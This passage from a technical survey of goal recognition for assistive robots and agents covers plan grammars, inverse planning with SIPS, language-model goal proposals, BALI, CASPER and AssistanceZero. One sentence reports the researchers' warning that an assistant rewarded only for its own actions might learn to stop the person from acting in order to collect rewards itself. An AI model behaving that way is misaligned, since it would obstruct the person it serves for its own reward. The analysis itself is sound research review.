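*Learning Combinatory Categorial Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Geib and Kantharaju, 2018) learns both the rules and their probabilities. The learner receives complete sequences of actions, each labelled with its goal. At first, every action has one simple category. For each sequence, the learner generates more complex categories that could explain it, each with at most two requirements. It raises the probability of those that lead to the right goal and drops those that become too improbable. The limit on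 requirements forces it to find reusable subplans rather than memorise every sequence.

The learned grammars recognized goals late, after an average of 57% to 94% of the actions, depending on the domain. They did worst on a shortened version of the emergency data, on which Blaylock and Allen's recognizer had needed only about half of the actions. In two of the five domains, the researchers had copied each sequence 50 times before dividing the data, so most of the test plans had already appeared in training. Results from those two domains therefore give little evidence of how well the grammars handle new plans.

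In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model proposes short Python programs that might describe how an agent behaves, and Bayesian inference weights each program by how well it predicts the agent's actions. This means people don't have to write the rules by hand, but a program may describe the agent's behavior without stating a goal.

### Behaviour that does not parse

A grammar gives zero probability to any sequence that its rules can't produce. If a person boils water and then fills a hot-water bottle, the tea and pasta grammar can't explain both actions, and Yappr's basic algorithm fails.

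The usual fix is to let any action be a goal in itself. Goldman, Geib and Miller recommend this partly because people who run control systems often check a temperature without meaning to change it. If idle checks are common, a check should be only weak evidence for a plan to raise the temperature.

The repair keeps the recognizer running, but it may not correct the wrong conclusion. Suppose each action has a 1% prior of being an end in itself. Filling the bottle can only stand alone, so it multiplies the probability of every explanation by 0.01 and favours none of them. The boiling could still be for tea (0.6) or pasta (0.32), or it could stand alone (0.01), so the posterior for tea is still about 0.65 (0.6/0.93). (This leaves out the choice among pending actions, which would gradually count against tea if the person never took out a tea bag.) The recognizer has explained the bottle without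 connecting it to the hot water, and the robot may still fetch a mug. The extra rules also require more computation, because every explanation gains one more possible continuation at each step.

### Grammars that generate goals

All of these grammars describe many ways to pursue goals that somebody has listed. Yappr's test libraries contained a huge variety of action sequences, but still only 100 goals. A grammar can also generate the goals themselves. Take two rules for a meal with ten possible dishes:

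- Meal → serve a dish (0.7)
- Meal → serve a dish, then Meal (0.3)

The second rule contains the symbol it expands, so the grammar generates infinitely many meals and gives each a prior probability. If all dishes are equally likely, soup alone has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and soup followed by pasta has 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.0021. Meals of more than three courses have a combined probability of 0.027. Very few rules are needed to specify an infinite space, although two rules this simple can't express that people rarely serve cake before soup.

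Real goals are more varied, as Davidson, Todd and colleagues found in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024). They asked people to invent a single-player game in a simulated bedroom full of toys. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and two games that were too complicated, they translated each of the remaining 98 games by hand into a program that scores a record of what a player does. One game might award a point each time the player throws a ball from the rug and it lands in the bin.

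The programs shared many parts. The researchers counted 126 different structures, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, but 63 appeared only once. If people's goals generally follow this pattern, a designer can cover much of what people want with a few rules, but will keep meeting goals that need new ones. Davidson's group could add to their language whenever a game didn't fit it, but an assistant can't do that as easily in the middle of a task.

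The grammar alone was a poor guide to which games people would invent. Even with rule probabilities fitted to the human games, random samples from it scored badly and covered little of the space. A context-free rule chooses each part without regard to the others, so it can produce a game that defines a throw and never scores it. The researchers therefore trained a separate measure of how human a game looks:

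$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

Here $\phi(g)$ lists 89 features of game $g$, and $\theta$ contains their weights. The features include whether the game's parts refer to each other and whether players had ever done what it requires. For each of the 98 games, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies by randomly replacing part of its program, and chose weights that score the originals above the copies. An evolutionary search then produced 2,000 high-scoring games, each with a different combination of features such as throwing and stacking.

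A hundred people gave 892 evaluations of a selection of games. Their ratings did not differ significantly between human games and generated games with the same combination of features. They found generated games with new combinations harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like. Raters often disagreed, so the test could have missed small differences. The human games filled only 47 of the 2,000 combinations, so the model did well near the examples it had learned from and less well across most of the space. When the researchers trained the measure on 78 games and held back 20, the results were about as good, including for games like the ones held back.

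Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as a prior for inferring people's goals, but they have not tested this. Their software can already check a record of someone's behaviour against a program, but a recognizer would also need to predict how people act before they score. Some goals may not fit the format, and the researchers give the example "I want to do well in school".

The score $f$ would also need to be modified to work as a prior. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so no program can score below a fixed minimum. If each program were weighted by $e^{f(g)}$, the total over infinitely many programs would be infinite, and the weights could not be normalized into probabilities. Multiplying each weight by the program's probability under the grammar would solve this. A recognizer could then compare any two goals without computing the total, but it would still have to find the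 few goals worth comparing.

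## Proposing candidate goals as evidence arrives

A person's actions so far narrow down what they are likely to want. If someone has boiled water and taken out a tea bag, an observer can guess that they want tea without considering every possible breakfast. A proposal distribution is a quick procedure that suggests goals from clues like these. The recognizer then applies inverse planning to each suggested goal and discards those that would make the person's actions irrational.

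### People who plan a few steps at a time

Inverse planning needs a model of how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people rarely work out a whole plan in advance. Its simulated person searches for a plan until they have examined a limited number of states, follows the partial plan to a promising state, and then plans again from there. The limit is random, with medium values most common and very large ones rare. The search is also noisy, and examines state $s$ next with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$, where $f(s,g)$ is the estimated total cost of reaching goal $g$ through $s$, and $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise.

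This model can explain failures. In one of their examples, someone in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. They use their first key on the nearest door, not realising they should have collected two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. A recognizer that compares complete plans can't handle this, because no plan for the blue gem is left. The bounded planner model attributes the mistake to the person not searching far enough, so the blue gem remains the best explanation.

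The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter in which each particle is a guess at the person's goal and current partial plan. SIPS extends a plan only when the person reaches its end or departs from it, so most observations need little new planning. On a computer-security problem with 20 goals, SIPS took 28 seconds per step on average, and after three quarters of the actions it ranked the true goal first 87% of the time. A method designed to compute a full Boltzmann policy for each goal took 1,069 seconds per step and did no better than chance. In a pilot study, eight people judged ten paths through the maze. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with a version of the policy method that was given the paths in advance.

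However, SIPS used ten particles for every goal on its list, and no list had more than 20 goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the complexity of exact inference with bounded planners as $O(GBT)$, where $G$ is the number of goals, $B$ is the planning budget per step, and $T$ is the number of steps. With 807 words as possible goals, a budget of 100, and 12 steps, exact inference takes about 970,000 units of search. Bounding the planner keeps $B$ small, but $G$ still doubles with each optional item on the breakfast table.

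### Propose, weight and prune

The open-ended version of SIPS replaces the list with a proposal distribution, $Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and the latest action. After each action, the algorithm goes through six steps:

1. **Propose.** Draw $N$ new goals from $Q$.
2. **Simulate.** For each new goal, run the bounded planner from the first step up to now, to find out how someone with that goal would have acted.
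3. **Weight.** Give each new goal the weight
$$w = \frac{P(g, \pi_{1:t}, s_{0:t}, a_{1:t})}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}$$
The numerator combines the goal's prior with the probability of everything the person has done so far, given the simulated plans $\pi_{1:t}$.
4. **Reweight.** Update the plans for goals kept from earlier steps, and multiply each of their weights by the probability of the latest action.
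5. **Resample.** Draw $N$ goals from the old and new ones together, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
6. **Merge.** Combine identical goals and add up their weights.

Dividing by $Q$ in the third step keeps a goal from being rated more probable just because the proposal suggests it often. If "pink" and "think" have the same prior but the proposal suggests "pink" five times as often, each copy of "pink" gets a fifth of the weight. Over many draws, any difference between their total weights then comes from the evidence.

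An action can be decisive evidence against a candidate goal, as an example from *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* shows. Someone puts I on top of N and K, which suggests they are spelling "pink". Then they put T on top of P. A recognizer that only completes words would still suggest "pink", because I, N and K need only a P. But someone who wanted to use the P would be unlikely to have covered it.

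To put numbers on this, suppose that T was sitting on H, that P stood alone, and that "think" is the other candidate. The person takes two actions: they lift T off H, then put it on P. Someone spelling "think" has to lift T to reach H, and can leave it on P as easily as on the table. Someone spelling "pink" has no reason to do either. If every action costs 1 and $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model gives:

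| Goal | Lift T off H | Put T on P | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| pink | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| think | 0.787 | 0.440 | 0.347 |

The two actions favour "think" by about 55 to 1. If both words had equal weight beforehand, "pink" now has less than 2% of the total and will probably disappear in the next resampling.

### Goals that the proposal misses

Only the first step adds new goals. If $Q$ gives a goal zero probability in every situation the person passes through, that goal is in practice outside the hypothesis space. The algorithm never simulates or weights it, even if it has a substantial prior and would explain the actions well. Dividing by $Q$ can't fix this, because the correction applies only to goals that have been drawn from $Q$.

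A low probability causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the proposal draws the true goal 1% of the time. With two draws after each of six actions, the true goal has an 11% chance of coming up at least once. With 50 draws after each action, the chance is 95%.

Proposing the right goal is harder when goals have many parts. Suppose a recognizer guesses whether the person wants each of 30 items. If it is right 90% of the time on each item, it gets the whole set right about 4% of the time, and 50 draws will probably include the correct set. If it is right 70% of the time, 50 draws have about one chance in 900 of including it. The number of draws needed can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of parts, depending on how much the clues reveal about each part.

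For Block Words, the proposal in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* completes partial words using an n-gram model, which predicts each letter from the few before it. Drawing a word takes almost no time. The proposal first tries to complete the tower the person has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, it checks whether the person might have moved the last block to reach one underneath. Otherwise it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words.

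These details matter most when there are few particles. With two particles, the recognizer gave the true word an average probability of 0.153 using this proposal and 0.115 using one that always picked a tower at random. With 50 particles, the averages were 0.176 and 0.160. Inverse planning can make up for some of a weak proposal's mistakes, but it needs more candidate goals to do so.

### What people guessed in Block Words

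The researchers compared the algorithm with 100 people. Each person watched eight of 16 animated scenarios in which someone stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, and typed guesses as the tower grew. The participants knew only that the word had three to eight letters. Depending on the scenario, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. A correct guess earned a bonus, which shrank with each other guess on the person's list.

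The scenarios fell into four conditions. In the first, the person stacked the blocks roughly in order, so completing the visible letters was enough to guess the word. In the second, some obvious completions would have made the person's moves irrational, as with "pink". The third contained garden paths, in which the first few moves suggested a word but only freed up other blocks. The fourth used long or uncommon words: "aft", "chump", "wizard" and "banish".

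Similarity between two distributions of guesses was their overlap divided by their union, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no words. With two particles, open-ended SIPS scored about 0.35 against the human guesses, and it scored between 0.33 and 0.36 across all particle counts. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and the proposal without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two random halves of the human participants scored 0.44 against each other.

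The gap between 0.35 and 0.31 is small, and part of it may come from how the models were tuned. The researchers fitted them to these same guesses, first fitting the shared settings using exact inference and then fitting further settings that only the sampling methods have. The individual scenarios are stronger evidence. In one, the person put M on top of F, which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People's guesses reflected this, as did the results of both methods that use inverse planning, but the results of the proposal alone did not.

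People also made errors that exact inference avoids. In a garden-path scenario, both people and open-ended SIPS with two particles were still guessing "atom" and "custom" after eight actions. With more particles, the algorithm tended to recover from such errors because it kept adding new candidates. In the "chump" scenario, the early moves suggested "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability after ten actions, while most people and the two-particle version did not identify it until the twelfth and last action.

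For an assistant, accuracy and speed matter more than resemblance to people. These are the results with the faster of two planner settings, on a laptop:

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 10 particles | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
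| Open-ended SIPS, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposal only, 50 particles | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

The probabilities are low because there are hundreds of possible words, and a uniform guess would give the right one a probability below 0.01. Extra particles didn't raise the average, but they made the results much more consistent. With two particles, the recognizer often either gives the right word a probability near 1 or leaves it out of the candidates entirely, which makes it hard to decide whether to help. A more thorough planner raised the average to 0.204 with 20 particles, at 2.1 seconds per action. Exact inference with that planner reached 0.186 and took 38 seconds.

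An approximation can beat exact inference here because exact inference is exact only for its own model of the person. The researchers also designed these scenarios by hand, and the proposal probably favours the kind of word they chose. The speed is the more important result, but a space of 807 words is still small enough to enumerate. The experiment shows that a good proposal can replace a long list, but not how well this works when the possible goals can't be listed.

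### Proposals from language models

Letter statistics can't suggest goals in a kitchen, but a large language model can, without anyone writing a proposal by hand. A designer still has to decide what will check the suggestions.

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes short Python programs that describe what the demonstrator might have intended. A motion planner scores how rational the demonstrations would have been under each program, and the vision-language model uses the scores to propose better programs. After one demonstration, the robot's success rate on new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods without this check, and after three it was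 28 points higher. The programs can express a huge range of goals, but the robot could only pick up, move and place things.

Other systems use language models both to propose hypotheses and to evaluate them. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), the models propose and weight hypotheses about what someone is thinking, in a procedure modelled on a particle filter. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes someone who has to book a restaurant for a colleague, Alice, without knowing what she likes. A language model generates 20 hypotheses about her tastes, and Bayesian updating on her actions then singles out the correct ones. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) present GOOD, a method that infers goals from conversation alone.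 After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals, compares them in pairs, and drops the sets that lose too often. They do not claim that the method converges on the right answer. Without a planner, recognizers like these depend on one kind of model both to propose a goal and to detect when it doesn't fit.

### BALI: speech and actions in a kitchen

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a system that combines what a person says with what they do. The person begins with a loose request, such as "something sweet and healthy", and then takes turns with a robot to prepare a meal. After each turn, a language model summarises the interaction, updates a list of plausible dishes, and scores how well each one fits the requests and actions so far.

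The robot chooses its own action by looking a few turns ahead and adding up scores for how well each action fits each plausible dish and each stated preference. Suppose oatmeal and parfait are equally plausible. Boiling water might score 0.9 for oatmeal and 0 for parfait, while cutting fruit scores 0.7 and 0.8. Cutting fruit has the higher total, 1.5 to 0.9, so the robot can help without knowing which dish the person wants. It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting the person.

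Ghose's group ran 967 simulated trials with 30 recipes, which took about 23 steps on average. In the open case, nobody gave the robot the list of recipes. A mistake is an extra step that the recipe didn't need, and the last two columns show how often the right dish was the robot's first guess or among its top three:

| Method | Mistakes | First guess | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only (small) | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
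| Language model only (large) | 11.4 | 45% | 75% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions (small model) | 4.1 | 75% | 99% |
| BALI with questions (large model) | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

When it asked no questions, BALI made less than half as many mistakes as any alternative, although its first guess was hardly better than GOOD's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from looking ahead and choosing actions that suit several dishes, rather than from better recognition. GOOD was also at a disadvantage because it ignores actions, which revealed much of the simulated people's goals. Questions helped most with the first guess, and the robot asked roughly two per meal.

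Some of the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. With questions, the last wrong guess supposedly came within the first 7% of the interaction, which would make the first guess right at least 93% of the time, not 75% to 79%. BALI also identified the dish more often without the list of recipes than with it. With the list, its first guess was right 64% of the time, even when it asked questions. The number of mistakes makes more sense, falling from 4.1 to 1.6 when the small-model version had the list, and to zero when it also had a library of ways to make each dish.

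The language model could name any dish as a goal, but the 30 true goals were pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which any large language model is likely to suggest. So the trials didn't test whether BALI could find a dish that its language model would rarely suggest. The simulated people also never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues tried the system with a real robot only three times, with members of their research group who announced each action aloud. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

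### Proposals while a person steers the robot

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot, for example with a joystick, and an assistant can take over some of the work once it knows what the person is trying to do. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses one vision-language model to list plausible tasks from the robot's camera image, and a second to choose among them based on how the user has been moving the robot. The system runs the inference several times in parallel. If enough of the answers agree, it asks the user for permission to take over.

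Thirteen people used a mobile robot for three tasks, such as fetching a jar of pasta and pouring it into a container of their choice. They succeeded 88.9% of the time with CASPER and 76.4% with manual control. Two older assistants, which infer the target mainly from the robot's movements towards nearby objects, did worse than manual control, at 40.3% and 45.0%. In one test of inference alone, such a method predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it. CASPER correctly chose the pan.

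A goal in CASPER is one of eight skills, such as picking up, pouring or pushing a door open, usually applied to one object or place. With 20 objects in view, that makes at most 160 goals. Goals can involve new objects freely, but someone has to add a skill before they can involve a new kind of action.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, drop the fixed set of skills. In their particle filter, from September 2026, a language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals made of any action and an object, such as "open the oven". It does this many times in parallel, and the system groups equivalent answers. To decide when it has enough, it uses the Good–Turing estimate of coverage:

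$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. The system stops when the estimated coverage $\hat{C}$ reaches 0.95. Suppose that 20 proposals include "open the oven" 12 times, "pick up the sponge" seven times and "push the microwave" once. Then $\hat{C} = 1 - 1/20 = 0.95$, so the system stops. It drops "push the microwave" and gives the other two goals starting weights of 12/19 and 7/19, or about 0.63 and 0.37.

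The user's joystick movements then change the weights. For each goal, the system computes how the robot would move to help, and multiplies the goal's weight by $e^{\beta(\text{sim}+1)}$, where sim is the cosine similarity between that movement and the user's (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they are opposite) and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weights respond. If the similarity is 0.9 for the sponge and 0.1 for the oven, and $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the odds of the sponge by 2.2, so its weight rises from 0.37 to 0.57, 0.74 and then 0.87. Once a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot starts to help, but its movements make up only a tenth of the combined command, so the user can always override it. If the user's movement points away from what every goal would require, the robot leaves them in full control, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals.

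The coverage estimate measures how likely the language model's next suggestion is to repeat an earlier one, not how likely the user's goal is to be on the list. If the model never suggests putting the sponge in the microwave, coverage can reach 100% while the user is doing exactly that. Dropping goals that the model suggested only once also removes unusual goals that it did generate. The starting weights come directly from how often the model suggested each goal, so this method, unlike open-ended SIPS, has no separate prior to correct the model's biases.

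Twelve people compared this particle filter system with manual control, with CASPER, and with SAPS, which blends the user's commands with those of a pretrained robot model. Users told SAPS their goal aloud, while the other two assistants had to infer it. On tasks for which the designers had supplied skills or training, the particle filter had a higher success rate and a shorter total time than SAPS or CASPER. Its success rate and total time were similar to those of manual control, but users spent less time steering. On new tasks, the particle filter started with no skills, so users did everything themselves on the first attempt. It then wrote skills based on what they had done, and by the third attempt every user succeeded. SAPS had a success rate of about 67%. Eleven of the twelve users preferred the particle filter, and one preferred manual control.

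CASPER did much worse here than in its own study, and users complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. Differences in the model, tasks and robot could explain this. Liu's group ran CASPER on GPT-4o, while Fu's group ran both CASPER and their own system on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. In both studies, a goal was a single step involving at most one object, so neither system had to infer a goal with many parts, such as everything a person wants on the breakfast table.

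## Representing many goals at once by their parts

A recognizer that proposes whole goals has to get every part of a goal right at once. An alternative is to estimate each part separately. If the goal is to set a breakfast table, for example, the recognizer can track which items must be on the table, which can't be, and how likely the others are. This representation is compact, but it can miss links between parts, like the one between butter and toast.

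### Ruling out goals that don't fit

In 1995, Lesh and Etzioni built a recognizer that starts with every goal on its list and removes those that don't fit the observed actions. They assumed that people take no irrelevant actions, meaning that each action either helps to achieve the goal directly or makes a later action possible. A plan can still be inefficient, as long as every step contributes something.

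The test domain was Unix, an operating system that people control by typing commands. Suppose someone opens a folder called "papers" and then searches the file paper.tex for the word "motivating". There are three candidate goals: to find a file named paper.tex, to find a file with that name that contains "motivating", and to find a free printer. The recognizer draws a graph whose nodes are the observed actions, the types of action that might come next, and the goals. At first, arrows connect every node to every other. The recognizer then prunes the graph:

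1. It removes an arrow if the action at its start does nothing that the action or goal at its end needs. Checking the printer queue doesn't help anyone search a file, for example.
2. It removes arrows that point back in time, since an action can't have helped an earlier one.
3. It removes a goal if any observed action no longer has a path to it. Searching inside a file contributes nothing to finding a printer, or to finding a file by name alone, so both of those goals go.
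4. It removes a type of action that has no path to any remaining goal, such as checking the printer queue.

The recognizer repeats these checks until nothing changes, which here leaves one goal. It never constructs a complete plan, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. It removes only goals that its assumptions rule out. It may not always remove all of them, but it did in the experiments.

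Lesh and Etzioni tested the recognizer on students' commands, with 22 types of action and 249 goals: 129 kinds of file search, 15 other tasks, and the 105 pairs of those 15 tasks. The recognizer took an average of 1.4 seconds per action on a workstation of the time, but it often failed to rule out many of the goals. For example, students looking for a file named "core" only opened folders and listed their contents. Those actions fit almost any file search, so more than half of the goals remained at the end.

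An assistant may still be able to help when several goals remain. When students were compressing all the large files in a folder, the recognizer was left with that task alone and the 14 pairs of tasks that included it. All 15 goals involve compressing the files, so an assistant could start on that. Lesh and Etzioni call this subset convergence. When students searched for a file that contained "motivating" and had a name ending in ".tex", the remaining goals converged after four actions on average, 12 actions before the students finished.

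### Storing only the weakest and strongest goals

A list of every combination of the 15 tasks, rather than just the pairs, would have 32,767 entries. To avoid such lists, Lesh and Etzioni use the version space, a representation that Tom Mitchell developed for machine learning. Their recognizer takes a list of conditions and treats any combination of them as a possible goal. It stores only the weakest and strongest goals that fit the observations, and these boundaries represent everything between them. Lesh and Etzioni outlined the idea in 1995 and developed their recognizer further in *Scaling Up Goal Recognition* (1996).

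Suppose the cupboard holds ten breakfast items and the person has put out bread and butter. The weakest goal that fits is bread and butter alone, and the strongest is all ten items. Each of the other eight items may or may not be part of the goal, so there are 256 possible goals, but the recognizer stores only the weakest and the strongest. If the person knows that the jam has run out, the strongest goal loses jam and 128 possible goals remain. If they then put out the milk, the weakest goal gains milk and 64 remain. Lesh and Etzioni report that for one class of goals, checking $n$ goals is enough to determine which of $2^n$ goals fit. With 30 optional items, a goal space of this kind would need 30 checks instead of about a billion.

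The boundaries can be larger than this. If the person takes out a knife, it could be for toast or for fruit, so there are two weakest goals. Five such actions, each with its own pair of possible purposes, would give 32 weakest goals. The recognizer can't shorten this list by storing a separate status for each item, because "toast or fruit" describes the two items together.

If there is a single weakest goal, the person wants everything in it, so a robot can safely fetch those things. If there is a single strongest goal, achieving it also satisfies the person, as long as the extra conditions do no harm. For example, a file that meets every condition the user might have in mind also meets the ones they do have. But at breakfast, this approach would put nine items on the table for someone who might want only three.

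A version space also gives no reason to prefer one of the 64 tables to another, even if some are unusual. In *Goal Recognition through Goal Graph Analysis*, Hong (2001) criticises the 1995 recognizer for leaving too many goals. Hong's own method keeps a goal only if the observed actions have at least partly achieved it and most of those actions contribute to it. Very few goals usually remain, but the method is better suited to explaining past actions than predicting future ones. It also goes back to scoring a list of candidate goals. Hong tested it with up to 100,000 candidates, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to their number.

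Elimination is also fragile because one irrelevant action can permanently rule out the true goal. Lesh (1997), in *Adaptive Goal Recognition*, addresses this by adapting the recognizer to each person's habits. In one experiment, a simulated cook sometimes did pointless things, such as adding butter to a pan while making poached eggs. The original recognizer would conclude that the cook didn't want poached eggs. The adapted one learned from 100 earlier tasks which actions to disregard. The cook stopped as soon as the recognizer identified the goal, so fewer actions mean earlier recognition. When 29% of the actions were pointless, the cook took 21.4 actions per goal with the original recognizer and 9.0 with the adapted one. The adapted recognizer never named a wrong goal in these tests, but it failed to name any goal more often as the variety of pointless actions grew.

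### Recognizing the type of goal and its details separately

When goals come in types with slots to fill, a recognizer can infer the type and the contents of each slot separately. Blaylock and Allen, in *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition* (2004), use this approximation:

$$P(G \mid O) \approx P(T \mid O)\prod_{j} P(V_j \mid T, O)$$

Each goal has a type $T$ and a value $V_j$ in each slot $j$. The type "Move this file to that folder" has two slots, the file and the folder. With 1,000 files and 100 folders, this type covers 100,000 goals, but the recognizer needs only one prediction for the type and one for each slot.

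Blaylock and Allen's recognizer learns how often the object of an action fills a particular slot, so it can predict a value that never appeared in its training data, such as a new file. A recognizer that learned about each value separately could not do this. Suppose that in past cooking sessions, the item someone took out of the cupboard was the main ingredient 40% of the time, and the item they chopped was the main ingredient 60% of the time. Now someone takes out celeriac, which is not in the training data. The recognizer assigns 0.4 to celeriac and 0.6 to "don't know". When the person chops the celeriac, that action alone gives 0.6 to celeriac and 0.4 to "don't know". The combined weight on "don't know" is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, which leaves 0.76 for celeriac.

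The recognizer names a value only if its weight is greater than the weight on "don't know", so it names nothing after the first action and names celeriac after the second. The rule for combining the weights comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that can assign weight to a whole set of possibilities. The recognizer doesn't need to list the possible ingredients, and the work per update depends on the number of actions so far, not on the number of objects in the world. But it can't name an ingredient that the person hasn't touched.

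That limit mattered in practice when Blaylock and Allen tested the recognizer on 457 sessions they had recorded of people carrying out tasks on Linux, with 19 types of goal. When the recognizer was given the type and named a single value for a slot, the value was right 84% of the time. It named the right value at only 37% of opportunities, partly because the person's commands had included that value at only 56% of them. Recognizing the type was harder. The best guess was right 35% of the time, although the top three included the right type 74% of the time when the recognizer's confidence was high enough for it to make a prediction. Some types were very similar, such as finding a file by its name and finding one by its extension. A later version, in *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods*, can name the type and fill only some of the slots, which lets it make useful predictions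 earlier.

The formula treats the slots as independent once the type is known. They were independent in this experiment because a program assigned the tasks and chose each slot's value at random (Blaylock, 2005). A person choosing their own tasks might always move drafts to one folder and invoices to another, and the formula would not capture that connection.

### AssistanceZero: a prediction for every block

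The Minecraft assistant introduced earlier, AssistanceZero, keeps a separate belief about each block. The game's grid has 1,100 locations (11 × 10 × 10), each containing either air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see the house they are supposed to build. Both the person and the assistant gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

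Ten options at each of 1,100 locations would make $10^{1100}$ arrangements, but the target houses are smaller than the grid. They come from a collection in which people had built any house they liked, and the game requires an empty margin on every side, so a house can occupy at most 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations. This allows $10^{576}$ arrangements. Laidlaw and colleagues give the number of possible goals as about $10^{400}$ without deriving it. One way to get that number is to allow about five plausible options at each of the 576 locations. Most arrangements are jumbles that no one would build, so the size of the space isn't a good measure of how hard the houses are to predict.

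The assistant's neural network takes the current grid as input and keeps a memory of what has happened so far. For each location, it outputs a probability for each of the ten options, or 11,000 numbers in all. The score is a sum over blocks, so these probabilities are enough to evaluate an action. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. At a probability of 0.3, the expected reward is $-0.4$, and the assistant would do better to wait.

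The network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates the total future reward. The assistant uses all four outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Choose an assistant action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and those that the network recommends but the search has seldom tried.
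2. Draw an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. Update the imagined grid and calculate the expected reward from the block probabilities.
4. Continue in this way until the search reaches a situation it hasn't seen, then run the network on that situation.
5. Use the result to update the average reward of every action along the path.

The assistant ran 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in evaluation, about as many as a consumer graphics card could run in real time.

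During training, the assistant played about eight million steps with a simulated person. The training program had access to the target house each time, so it could correct the block predictions directly. The network's predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers penalised large departures from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to 18%. The assistant contributed nothing useful when it had no memory of earlier events.

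### Why separating prediction from action helped

Laidlaw's group compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. Each assistant worked with the same simulated person on 1,000 test runs with houses it hadn't seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
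|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO has to learn what the person wants and how to act on it from the same noisy reward. Early in training, almost every block it places is wrong, so it learns to place very few. The best version of PPO received rewards only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might learn to stop the person from acting to get the rewards itself. Also training PPO's network to predict the house didn't improve on that version. The last row shows that search matters mainly in training, because by the end the network has learned to choose good actions without it.

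### Choosing a model of the person

An assistant trained with a simulated person needs the simulation to behave like real people. Of the eight models compared, two learned to build houses by maximising reward, using PPO and AlphaZero. Three learned by imitation from 18 recorded sessions with five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with a human helper in the rest. The other three used piKL, which starts with the actions an imitation model predicts and uses tree search to find those that lead to more reward.

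Cross-entropy measures how well each model predicted the actions of people building alone, and lower is better. The other columns show how much of a house each model had finished after 5 and 20 minutes:

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | After 5 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, people alone | 2.11 | 13% | 58% |
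| Imitation, people with a helper | 2.13 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, people alone | 2.18 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, people with a helper | 2.25 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

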